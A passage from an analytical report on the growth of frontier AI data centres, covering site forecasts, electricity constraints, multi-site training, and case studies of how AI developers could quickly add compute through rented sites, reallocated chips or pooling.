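The gap has already started to fill in. Colossus 2 grew from 1.1 million H100e to 1.475 million by early December, which was almost exactly on the trend. In November 2025 Epoch AI had expected it to be the most powerful site of 2026, with 1.4 million H100e, which was about 5 per cent too low. In August 2026 Epoch AI projected a further rise to 1.8 million in February 2027, when a third building should open.

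The jump has also shrunk, mainly because Epoch AI changed its assumptions about the chips. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100e to 2.25 million on 30 October, without listing any change in the site's power. The new projection adds B300s and has fewer Rubin chips. Rubin's high 8-bit speed still makes the second phase look very large, because it would multiply the site's H100e count by 4.4 while the site's power would grow by a factor of 2.5.

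The first phase at Cedar Rapids is also late. In June, it was forecast to be running by mid-November 2026. According to Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids*, an October image showed three buildings that looked complete, with all their chillers installed. But many cars and trucks were parked beside them, which suggested that crews were still testing equipment, and Epoch AI moved the forecast opening to the end of December.

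Electricity caused the longest delay. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* reports that three buildings in Louisiana were complete in September 2026 and their cooling was nearly installed. Epoch AI still moved its estimate for the site's first large increase in capacity from January to December 2028, because the utility does not expect two gas plants beside the campus to start until then.

Goodnight's date has not changed but looks doubtful. A Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation filing, *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), gave 12 September 2026 as the completion date for the first building's interior. In July, Epoch AI's *Goodnight* expected the builder to miss that date and the building to open in December. The forecast of 2.0 million H100e requires all six buildings, and Cleanview reports that the last two will run entirely on gas turbines at the site. Baxtel's *Crusoe*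 reports that Texas paused the air permit for the campus's gas plant in September.

The largest forecast jump is now at Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft to complete the site by September 2027. Microsoft then changed the design, and images from May 2026 showed the company preparing the ground for nine new buildings in place of the original plan. Epoch AI now projects 4.5 million H100e there by May 2028, twice the figure for Cedar Rapids but only a little over half the trend value for that date.

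If the newer dates hold, the largest site will grow only about 1.5-fold between December 2026 and November 2027, instead of the usual 3.3-fold a year. This is weak evidence that single sites are growing more slowly, because the dates and the chips could change again. A developer could also repeat the speed of Colossus 2, in which case a site that broke ground in December 2026 would reach a gigawatt 16 months later, in April 2028.

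The evidence only partly supports the predictable jumps hypothesis. Outsiders identified the important sites well in advance and often estimated their power closely. They were worse at predicting when chips would start running, and nearly all their date errors were in the same direction. They had little basis for predicting the size of a jump in H100e when it depended on chips that the owner had not yet installed. In June, Epoch AI reviewed every known site that could plausibly take the record and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than its trend through 2028. Most revisions since then have lowered or delayed the forecasts, which makes an unexpectedly high record less likely.

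### How early growth shows, and what stays hidden

Public records can give more than two years' warning of a new site. Crusoe submitted tax documents for the Goodnight site in August 2024, nine months before construction began and 15 months before Google announced the project. The first building should open about 28 months after that filing. The shortest warning in the build-time table is eight months, from land clearing at Colossus 2 to its first cluster of 278,000 H100e. The warning could be shorter if a developer already has a building and a power supply.

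Expansion of an existing site is also visible in advance. Colossus 2 grew fourfold between January and June 2026, well above the usual pace, but satellite images from January already showed one large array of cooling fans almost complete and two more under construction.

Analysts can also use images to correct a company's claims. Elon Musk announced on 17 January 2026 that Colossus 2 was running as the world's first gigawatt training cluster, in a post quoted in 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Epoch AI estimated that the site had 239 MW of IT power that month.

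Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess from satellite images because they have no obvious cooling fans outside. At New Carlisle, the analysts had to rely on roofs, generators and permits. They got confirmation in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business mentioned about 500,000 Trainium2 chips in Indiana. Some later openings in the database are still estimates. Oracle confirmed in September 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, but it gave no date for the other two. Epoch AI extrapolated their November opening from the pace of earlier buildings, so that date doesn't prove that the June forecast for Abilene was right.

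Outsiders usually cannot see which chips a site contains. On 6 November 2026 Epoch AI cut its estimate for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China, from 97,000 to 53,000 H100 equivalents after changing the assumed mix of chips, but its estimate of the site's power fell by only 1 per cent. Satellite images can give a fairly good estimate of how much power a site could draw, but the same power can support very different amounts of computing.

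It can be unclear who uses a site even when the building is easy to see. Epoch AI lists Meta as the chip owner and user at Cedar Rapids but marks both entries as speculative. At Colossus 2, the users include Anthropic, a competitor of the owner. The planned user can also change during development. OpenAI had intended to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. An observer who had tracked the construction correctly would still have credited the growth to the wrong developer.

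The developer with the largest site does not necessarily have the most compute. Google has not had the largest site since September 2024, but Google DeepMind's compute stock was close to OpenAI's at the end of 2025. The database includes more than a dozen medium-sized Google sites. It covers less than half of the world's compute, so adding up a developer's known sites probably leaves out much of its total.

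It is even harder to tell whether a site is training a model. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Fairwater Atlanta could perform 23 GPT-4-scale training runs every month. That figure is the chips' capacity, and a site's owner may divide the site among several users and kinds of work, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. The public knows that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at Abilene because the company disclosed it in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age*. An infrared camera can show that a building is running, but the heat from training looks much like the heat from serving customers.

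## Power-sector evidence on how fast electricity can be supplied

Some of the buildings in the satellite record, such as Meta's in Louisiana, were ready before their electricity was. If such waits become normal, electricity will limit increases in AI training even when chips are available. Whether this happens depends on how quickly developers can get power and how much computing they can do with the power they already have.

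### What a gigawatt site needs

A site that draws 1 GW uses about as much electricity as 800,000 homes, according to EPRI, a research institute for the American power industry. High-voltage transmission lines carry the electricity from power stations to a substation at the site, where large transformers reduce the voltage and circuit breakers cut off any part that develops a fault. Smaller transformers reduce the voltage again for each building. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling and other losses, 710 to 830 MW of the gigawatt reaches the computing equipment.

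Operators also protect against power cuts. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional method, in which a substation with spares for its critical parts works 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time, and backup generators and batteries raise that to 99.999 per cent. AI developers now tolerate more interruptions. Meta aims for only 99 per cent at many of its AI data centres, which allows about 88 hours without power a year. These sites have no backup generators, which saves roughly $1 million per megawatt, or $1 billion at a gigawatt site. The lower target also makes a private power station more practical, because a plant serving one customer would need many spare machines to match the grid's reliability.

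### How long the equipment takes

The first row of this table comes from the magazine Works in Progress. The other rows come from Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells the forecasting models they used.

| What has to happen | Earlier wait | Recent wait |
|---|---|---|
| Connect a power plant to the US grid (median) | Under 20 months (2005) | 55 months (2023) |
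| Get a gas turbine | About 18 months | 3–4 years |
| Get a transformer for a power plant | About 18 months | 3–4 years |
| Develop a gas power plant | About 2 years | At least 4 years |
| Develop a combined-cycle gas plant | – | 4–6 years in some regions |

A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat from its gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine. It gets the most electricity out of the gas but takes the longest to build.

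There is less evidence on how long a data centre waits for a connection. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a wait of more than 55 months for requests of 200 MW or more, but the figure is so close to the one for power plants that it may describe those instead. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that utilities often miss the dates they promise. A utility might promise 500 MW for 2027 and later move the date to 2029 because it can't get transformers and breakers sooner. Many utilities pay no penalty for these delays.

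Faster connection studies would help only to a limited extent. In PJM, the largest American grid, about 57 GW of proposed power plants have finished their studies and received or signed connection agreements. But since 2020, developers have abandoned about 24 GW of projects after signing, mostly because they could not get permits, equipment or finance.

Satellite images show few gas plants far enough along to open in 2026 or 2027. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues therefore expect the United States to add less than 10 GW of gas capacity in each of those years, and more from 2028. This part of the power shortage is about as easy to foresee as the data centres themselves.

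A developer that can't wait for a grid connection can generate power on its own site, which the industry calls "behind the meter". Large turbines are scarce, but smaller machines can do the same job. Reciprocating engines burn gas in cylinders, and fuel cells turn gas into electricity by a chemical reaction. Manufacturers such as Wärtsilä, Bergen Engines and Bloom Energy have sold enough of these to make the turbine shortage much easier to get around than many people feared. On-site power is mostly planned to start around 2027 and 2028, while grid connection dates often slip towards 2030.

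Batteries can't replace generators, because something still has to charge them. A four-hour battery covers a short evening peak but not a cold spell lasting several days. Once there are enough batteries to cover the brief shortages, each additional one helps the grid less.

### A shortage at the peak

A grid needs enough capacity for its busiest hour, plus a reserve for breakdowns. What it can offer a new data centre is roughly:

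spare capacity = reliable supply − peak demand − required reserve

A plant's reliable supply is the amount it can contribute when power is scarce. Solar panels count for much less than their maximum output because they all produce at about the same hours and fade before the evening peak. By this measure, the United States is adding barely 15 GW a year. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect data centres to add 21 GW of demand in 2026 alone, and other new users need power too. They forecast that spare capacity across the country will fall below zero by 2027. In its auction for 2027–28, PJM bought about 134.5 GW of reliable supply, 6.5 GW less than it needed to meet its reserve target.

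Many power plants have spare capacity outside the hours of peak demand. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (2026) found that higher demand would lead to few additional plants by 2030. Existing gas and coal plants would run more often and provide 55 to 85 per cent of the extra electricity. So a data centre that cut its use when demand peaked could draw on existing plants. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to data centres if they throttled their chips for 22 hours a year, which would barely slow a training run.

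Few data centres have a reason to offer this flexibility. *Power Access for AI*, from the think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), points out that no framework pays large users to cut demand when power is scarce. An advisory board to the US Energy Secretary also thought flexibility would help, since some inference can move to regions with spare power. But it concluded that data centres would still need firm supply, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*.

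In 2026 the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, introduced a process called Batch Zero, which Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe as formalising sites that combine their own generators with a grid connection. Utilities elsewhere increasingly ask data-centre companies for large deposits, bank guarantees or a promise to pay for power whether or not they use it. One company, Switch, arranged a multi-billion-dollar guarantee facility in 2026 for such obligations. These terms favour the richest developers and those with rich partners.

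### More computing from each gigawatt

In January 2019 the AI supercomputer with the highest power capacity used 13 MW, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026 the largest site, New Carlisle, had 1,037 MW for its computing equipment alone. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. The record for computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year.

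Better chips account for the gap, since 3.3 divided by 2.3 is about 1.4, which matches the yearly gain in work per watt. On a logarithmic scale, about 70 per cent of the growth in the computing record has come from more power and the other 30 per cent from better efficiency. Chip efficiency also explains how Colossus 2, with 946 MW of mostly Nvidia hardware, can have more computing capacity than New Carlisle, which uses Amazon's Trainium chips.

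The largest single sites will probably fall behind the trend of doubling in power every ten months. Epoch AI reports that the largest site now planned is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should have 2,263 MW for computing by spring 2028. If the trend continued from New Carlisle's current 1,037 MW, the largest site would have about 3,600 MW by then, 18 months from now. Reaching 2,263 MW instead means doubling every 16 months. A developer could still start a larger site and finish it by then, but would have to build faster than SpaceXAI did at Colossus 2.

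That doesn't necessarily stop training runs from growing. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) put GPT-4's training cluster at 22 MW and the one for Grok 3 and Grok 4 at about 150 MW. It projected that the largest runs would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and more than 4 GW by 2030. The planned sites are large enough for the 2028 projection, but none of the five largest on Epoch AI's list is large enough for the 2030 one.

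A developer can also get more computing without any new power by replacing its chips. OpenAI's site at Abilene makes a good example, because EPRI gives its planned size as 1.2 GW and 400,000 Blackwell GPUs, or 3 kilowatts per GPU including everything else on the site. A Rubin GPU needs 2.5 kilowatts in a site built to Nvidia's design, but suppose, cautiously, that a refitted Abilene needed 3 and could hold only the same number of chips:

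| Chips on the site | 8-bit capacity (H100e) | 16-bit capacity (in H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 Blackwell GPUs | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 400,000 Rubin GPUs | 3.5 million | 1.6 million |

The refit would provide about a year's usual growth in the single-site record at 8 bits, or about five months' worth at 16 bits. The new chips would fill about 5,600 racks. They would cost roughly $17 billion at the $3 million per rack that Epoch AI assumed for Blackwell, though Rubin racks may well cost more.

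A refit could produce a sudden increase in compute that satellite images would not show, since the building and its cooling might look unchanged. But the developer would have to wait in the same queue as everyone else for 400,000 new GPUs and stop using chips that still work. If it had spare power, it would do better to install the new chips elsewhere and keep the old ones running. Refits make most sense for a developer that can get chips more easily than power.

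### Whether power will run short before chips

CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* calls electricity the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Some in the industry agree, including Mark Zuckerberg, who has said that Meta would probably build bigger clusters if it could get the energy.

Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) argues instead that developers can pay for on-site generation and flexible power use, because power is a small part of their total costs. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) estimates that running an H100 for a year takes about $1,000 of electricity, while renting one costs more than $15,000. If on-site power cost twice as much as grid power, the extra cost would be less than 7 per cent of the rent. A month's delay would lose more in rent than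 the chip's electricity costs for a year.

A developer should be willing to pay several times the usual price for power that arrives sooner. The main disagreement is over whether paying more can get power sooner. High prices can bring engines, fuel cells and second-hand turbines onto the market, but they can't get a combined-cycle plant finished in one year or force a regulator to issue a permit. Levitt and Giuffre, analysts at S&P Global, expect demand from data centres to exceed what the grid can supply but don't expect it to go unmet. They think buyers will pay a premium for whatever supplies power quickly or when supply is tightest.

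The large sites finished in 2026 mostly support Epoch AI's view. New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene all reached about a gigawatt only a few months late. In August 2025, EPRI listed Abilene's target as 1.2 GW by 2026. By November 2026, the site had 824 MW of power for computing, or roughly 1 to 1.15 GW in total. It started with gas turbines, so the developer did not have to wait for grid power.

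The delayed projects show where that approach can fail. The new gas plants that Meta's Louisiana site relies on have delayed it by nearly a year. The paused air permit at Goodnight is for an on-site gas plant. Meta designed its Ohio campus, Prometheus, never to connect to the PJM grid, and it is well behind the original forecast, although construction may have contributed as much as power to the delay. A developer with a private plant doesn't depend on the utility's schedule but must still wait for equipment, gas pipelines and permits.

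These cases suggest that a well-funded developer can power a site of about 1 GW roughly on time. There is much less evidence for sites of several gigawatts, or for many developers doing this at once. In October 2025, Epoch AI knew of no AI data centre planning more than 1 GW of off-grid power. By June 2026, many leading developers were planning 5 GW or more in Texas, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, who considered only some of those projects credible.

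Power is also the main limit only if it is scarcer than chips. Memory makers expect memory supply to stay tight in 2028, when more gas plants should start to open. The two shortages could overlap for most of that time, so a developer that solved one would still be limited by the other.

### The war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 tested the argument about costs. Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz mostly stopped, which cut off about 20 per cent of the world's liquefied natural gas. Epoch AI reported in April that gas prices had risen about 70 per cent in Europe and Asia but stayed stable in the United States. American export terminals were already at capacity, so foreign buyers couldn't bid more gas away from power plants in the United States, where most AI data centres are.

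The danger to chip factories looked greater, because Taiwan and South Korea get 30 to 40 per cent of their electricity from gas, but Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten production. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3 per cent of its revenue. The Gulf also supplied about a third of the world's helium, which chip makers use to cool wafers. Epoch AI expected chip makers to outbid other buyers for the remaining supply.

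In late April, Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) still described the strait as effectively closed and chip makers' supplies as under threat. Later results fit Epoch AI's forecast better. SK Hynix, which makes much of its memory in South Korea, stayed highly profitable, and Nvidia shipped Rubin on schedule.

New data centres were more exposed than existing ones. Epoch AI thought a 10 to 20 per cent rise in total costs could stop some projects in Europe and Asia, where cloud companies have thinner margins than chip makers. In the Gulf, Iran struck Amazon and Oracle data centres, none of which were AI data centres, and its Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a gigawatt-scale site for OpenAI. In June, Epoch AI still expected the first phase of Stargate UAE to open at the start of December with the equivalent of 250,000 H100 chips.

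The war may have affected funding for AI more than the supply of electricity. Gulf funds were investing tens of billions of dollars a year in AI, much of it from oil and gas profits. The Information warned in March that higher oil prices could raise inflation and make the build-out harder to finance. Epoch AI judged the Gulf money significant but not critical, because worldwide spending on AI could soon pass $1 trillion a year.

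### Training across distant sites

If no single place can supply enough power, a developer can divide a training run among several sites. Epoch AI's October 2025 article describes a hypothetical 10 GW run at 23 sites between Illinois, Philadelphia and Georgia. Each site would sit beside an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of new optical fibre would connect them. The sites would hold about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs. In 100 days at 30 per cent of peak speed, they would perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4.

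The design uses data parallelism. Every site keeps a full copy of the model and uses its own part of each batch of training text to calculate a gradient, a list of how each of the model's parameters should change. The sites combine their gradients, make the same update to every copy and begin the next batch. They have to exchange only the gradients, but must do so after every batch.

Whether this is fast enough depends on a few quantities. The imagined model has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI estimated that batches could contain about 1.1 billion tokens before larger ones became wasteful:

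- The run needs 2,000 trillion / 1.1 billion, or about 1.8 million updates.
- Finishing in 100 days leaves about 4.8 seconds for each update.
- If communication may add no more than 5 per cent, each exchange has to take less than about 250 milliseconds.

Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres through the fibre. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10^15 bits, which a link carrying 6 × 10^15 bits per second can send in about 190 milliseconds. The total is about 220 milliseconds, just within the limit. If the chips did nothing useful during the exchanges, the run would take up to five days longer.

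Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, so an ordinary internet connection would be far too slow. Even so, Epoch AI estimated that the whole network would cost $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the racks. Epoch AI does not expect projects that train over the internet to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, although they are growing about 20-fold a year.

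Parts of this design already work. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, and in May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Nobody has shown that the method works at anything like 10 GW. The gas plants are also a weak point, because they have spare capacity only when the grid does not need them. In a heatwave some sites would have to slow down, and the others would have to wait for them at every update unless the developer gave the slow sites less work.

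Epoch AI expects developers to build the largest single sites they can before linking several sites for training. A single site has fewer links that can fail, and its owner needs permits from fewer authorities. It can also run any training method, including future ones that need much more communication. Utilities, however, prefer several moderate-sized customers to one enormous one, because smaller customers are easier to supply and easier to replace if they go bankrupt. Epoch AI therefore expects single sites for clusters up to about 1 GW, and networks of sites for clusters above 10 GW.

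A developer can't suddenly scale up training by combining distant sites unless fibre already connects them, since a cable across several states needs permits and construction. A developer that has connected its sites in advance could combine them for one training run without new buildings or power. Microsoft has said it is building such a network between its large AI data centres, including the Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

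## Case studies of sudden increases in a lab's computing power

A developer that decides to race needs chips as well as linked sites. It can build a site unusually fast, rent one from a competitor, take chips away from its customers and researchers, or combine its chips with another developer's. Fast building and renting are well documented. How much computing power the other two routes could add has to be inferred from estimates of who uses which chips.

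### Building a cluster in four months

xAI says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built its first large cluster in 122 days, after being told it would take 24 months, and then doubled it to 200,000 GPUs in another 92 days. The dates and estimates in this table come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*.

| Date | Computing capacity (H100e) | Power for computing | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | 0 (construction starts) | – | – |
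| 11 August 2024 | 25,000 | 35 MW | $1.3 billion |
| 2 September 2024 | 100,000 | 139 MW | $5.3 billion |
| 17 February 2025 | 200,000 | 278 MW | $10.5 billion |
| 22 July 2025 | 276,000 | 340 MW | $12.9 billion |

The doubling to 200,000 GPUs was slower than xAI's headline figure of 92 days suggests. The company's timeline has 276 days between breaking ground and reaching that total. Subtracting the 122 days taken to install the first 100,000 leaves 154 days, or about five months, so the 92 days probably cover only part of the work.

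xAI saved time on the building by converting a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, Tennessee. It saved time on power by bringing in mobile gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid. The site's second substation was still not quite connected in March 2025, six months after the first 100,000 chips started running, and satellite images first showed the third connected to the building in February 2026. The turbines carried a legal risk that other companies might not accept. Epoch AI lists a turbine permit from July 2025, ten months after those first chips started, and an appeal over it by the Southern Environmental Law Center.

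The 122 days also leave out most of the wait for chips. Edelman and Ho estimate that a large GPU order takes about six months to arrive, so xAI probably ordered the chips before construction began. The time from the decision to the first training run was therefore longer than four months.

xAI also put off some of the work. In September 2025 it was replacing the site's air-cooled chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that capacity fell by about a quarter until November.

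It is less clear whether the speed made the project more expensive. The total comes to about $38 million per megawatt, most of it presumably for chips. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that a draft of the filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at the later Colossus 2 site, roughly a quarter of the industry benchmark. That figure is too low to include chips, and SpaceX removed it before publication, so it is only weak evidence that fast building can be cheap.

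Colossus 1 was a much bigger jump for xAI than for the industry. The largest site before it, Google's in Papillion, Nebraska, had about 80,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI. But xAI was a newcomer, and ten months after construction began it released Grok 3, which set a record for training compute.

Even the fastest builder takes longer to build a larger site. The same company's Colossus 2 reached a gigawatt in 16 months, faster than any other site. At that point it had five or six times as much power for computing as Colossus 1 had in September 2024, and it had taken nearly four times as long to build.

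### Renting a competitor's data centre

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic had too few chips for its customers, and SpaceX, which had bought xAI, had a spare data centre, Colossus 1. Ji, in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, reports Elon Musk's statement that SpaceX had already moved its training to Colossus 2. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a less flattering explanation from Bloomberg, that SpaceX had run into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

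On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1. It expected to gain more than 300 megawatts of capacity and 220,000 GPUs "within the month", according to *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic was using the site by 1 June, less than four weeks after the announcement. Anthropic's 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom, signed in April, will not start to supply capacity until 2027.

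The lease soon grew to include part of Colossus 2. The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while capacity was still arriving, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion.

*Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what the two companies told regulators. In June, Anthropic's lease from SpaceX covered about 325,000 GPUs. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion into 2029. Its payments would be about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, which Anthropic expected in December. Either company can cancel with 90 days' notice, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term.

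Anthropic seems to have paid a high price to get computing power quickly. If the GPUs at Colossus 2 are Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100e, the June agreement covered roughly 540,000 H100e. The rent would then be about $28,000 a year for each H100e, nearly twice the roughly $15,000 that Epoch AI gave as the usual cost of renting an H100.

Anthropic's third-quarter results, examined in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), show the expense of short-term compute. Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of it that quarter and said that it "costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts. Total compute costs rose 77 per cent to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose 47 per cent to $17.0 billion. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in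 the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the short-term compute and a $2.0 billion accounting charge related to donations.

Colossus 1 was a modest addition for a developer of Anthropic's size. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100e at the end of 2025. If its stock was growing fourfold a year, it had about 1.9 million by early May, and Colossus 1 added 14 per cent, slightly more than a month's growth at that rate. The same addition would have almost quadrupled the stock of a developer with 100,000 H100e.

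Anthropic rented Colossus 1 to serve its subscribers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to use SpaceX’s Colossus 1 supercomputer for inference* (2026), so the lease did not lead directly to a larger training run. The lease could have freed other chips for training, but Anthropic has not said whether it did. Training one model on the whole site for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed would use about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 1.7 times Grok 4's training total.

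Few developers could copy this deal, because it depended on a competitor having a finished site that it did not want for its own models. SpaceX told regulators that it could easily find other customers for the chips because frontier computing capacity was scarce. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting a GPU had risen about 30 per cent that year. A lease also moves chips from one developer to another without adding to the world's supply.

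### Moving chips from customers and experiments

A developer that can't rent more chips can give its largest run a bigger share of the ones it has. Published figures suggest this share is usually small. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, of which roughly $500 million, or about 7 per cent, went to the final runs for the models it released. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving its models, according to Epoch AI.

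AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading developer will use about 20 per cent of its compute for training runs, 35 per cent for experiments and 20 per cent for generating synthetic data. Even though the forecast assumes the developer is racing, most of the compute goes to work other than training runs.

A worked example shows how much room this leaves. Take OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, and suppose that its largest run lasts 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed:

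| Share of chips on the largest run | Chips (H100e) | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 174,000 | 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50% | 870,000 | 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP |

A developer that raises the share of its chips used for one training run from 10 to 50 per cent gives the run five times the computing power without any new chips. This equals a year of growth on the usual trend, but the developer can do it only once. Going from 50 to 100 per cent would only double the computing power.

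Ten per cent of a developer's computing power is a reasonable starting point for a run the size of Grok 4, which was still the largest known run in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI. But some developers have used a much larger share. The GPT-4.5 run may have taken between a fifth and a half of the roughly 200,000 H100e that OpenAI had in mid-2024. A developer that already uses half of its computing power for one run can't gain another factor of five by raising that share.

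A developer can lose a lot of revenue by moving chips from customers to a training run. Suppose that it uses half its chips to serve customers, 40 per cent for experiments and other research, and 10 per cent for its largest run. To raise the run's share to half, it takes 20 percentage points from customers and 20 from research. It can then serve only 60 per cent as much as before. At Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, this would put up to $6.8 billion at risk over three months. The loss would be smaller if the developer cut off free users first, and larger if paying customers left and didn't come back.

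Research would also slow, though perhaps only modestly. In Tadepalli's model of software progress, halving the compute for experiments slows progress by about 27 per cent. If software normally improves threefold a year, the developer's software would be about 7 per cent behind where it would otherwise have been after three months, a small loss in exchange for a run five times as large.

The greater risk is spending so much on a run that turns out badly. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model, which he called a "big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view. He also estimated that a 10^27 FLOP run in early 2025 would have tied up around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, which he said would have been "pretty irresponsible". OpenAI has since added so many chips that the same run would have needed less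 than a fifth of the chips it had at the end of 2025.

Moving the chips is also harder than it looks from the arithmetic, because they are spread across several sites. At the end of 2025, the largest sites that OpenAI used were Fairwater Atlanta, with 370,000 H100e shared with Microsoft, and Abilene, with about 250,000. Even with every chip at both sites, OpenAI would have needed a third site to reach 870,000 H100e, and would have had to train across long distances. Anthropic was better placed because it had about 470,000 H100e, two fifths of its estimated total, at New Carlisle.

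A developer may not control all the chips that run its models. Cloud companies sell access to Claude and GPT models through their own services, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that the developer may be unable to reassign the chips running those services to research. These chips made up roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

### Combining several developers' chips

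Most of the world's AI chips are outside any one developer's reach. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the AI compute running at the end of 2025, and that the five largest developers together used less than half. Its later estimates for each developer, in the AI Chip Users explorer, show what pooling could have added at that date:

| Chips combined | H100e | Multiple of OpenAI's stock |
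|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 2.9 million | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX | 6.1 million | 3.5 |
| All AI chips running in the world | 12–16 million | 7–9 |

The totals are approximate, especially because Google DeepMind's stock could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e. They also assume that every chip is available, although the merged developers would still have customers to serve and experiments to run. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged and kept giving a tenth of their chips to the largest run, that run could be 1.7 times as large as OpenAI's alone. If they also raised the share to half, it could be more than eight times as large.

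The US government could in principle gather 3.5 times OpenAI's stock of chips by directing all five developers, which are all American, to work on one model. To go further, it would have to take chips from cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose advertisements and posts for social media. It could not reach the world total, because part of that is in China.

The chips would also be difficult to use together. OpenAI mainly uses Nvidia GPUs, Google DeepMind uses TPUs, and Amazon's Trainium2 probably made up about half of Anthropic's capacity. Software for one kind of chip does not run on another without changes. Anthropic has a system that spreads its work across several kinds, but it took "years of significant investment to build", according to the company's stock-market prospectus, described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).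 After a rushed merger, each kind of chip would probably do separate work, with one used for training and another for serving customers, for example.

Google could pool some compute without a merger. It had around 4 million H100e running at the end of 2025, about two and a half times what Google DeepMind used. About half of Google's AI compute went to its cloud business, whose outside customers include Anthropic. Google would have to break or renegotiate contracts to take those chips back, but it could reassign the chips that run its own products. Meta may have reassigned chips in this way in late 2025, when it promised its new AI lab "industry-leading levels of compute". Until then, about half of its AI chips had supported content and advertising, by outside estimates.

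The room for pooling shrinks as the leading developers outgrow the industry. The most that any developer could gain is one divided by its share of the world's compute. A developer with 12.5 per cent could gain a factor of eight. If its stock grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, its share rises by a third each year and the possible gain shrinks by a quarter:

| | End of 2025 | One year later | Two years later | Three years later |
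|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world compute | 12.5% | 17% | 22% | 30% |
| Largest possible gain | 8× | 6× | 4.5× | 3.4× |

If all five leading developers grew that fast, they would be using every AI chip in the world at some point between early 2028 and early 2029. Since other users will not give up all their chips, some of the five would have to slow down before then. Epoch AI calculated that fourfold growth could continue after that point only if global spending on AI infrastructure more than doubled every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

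### A month, six months and two years

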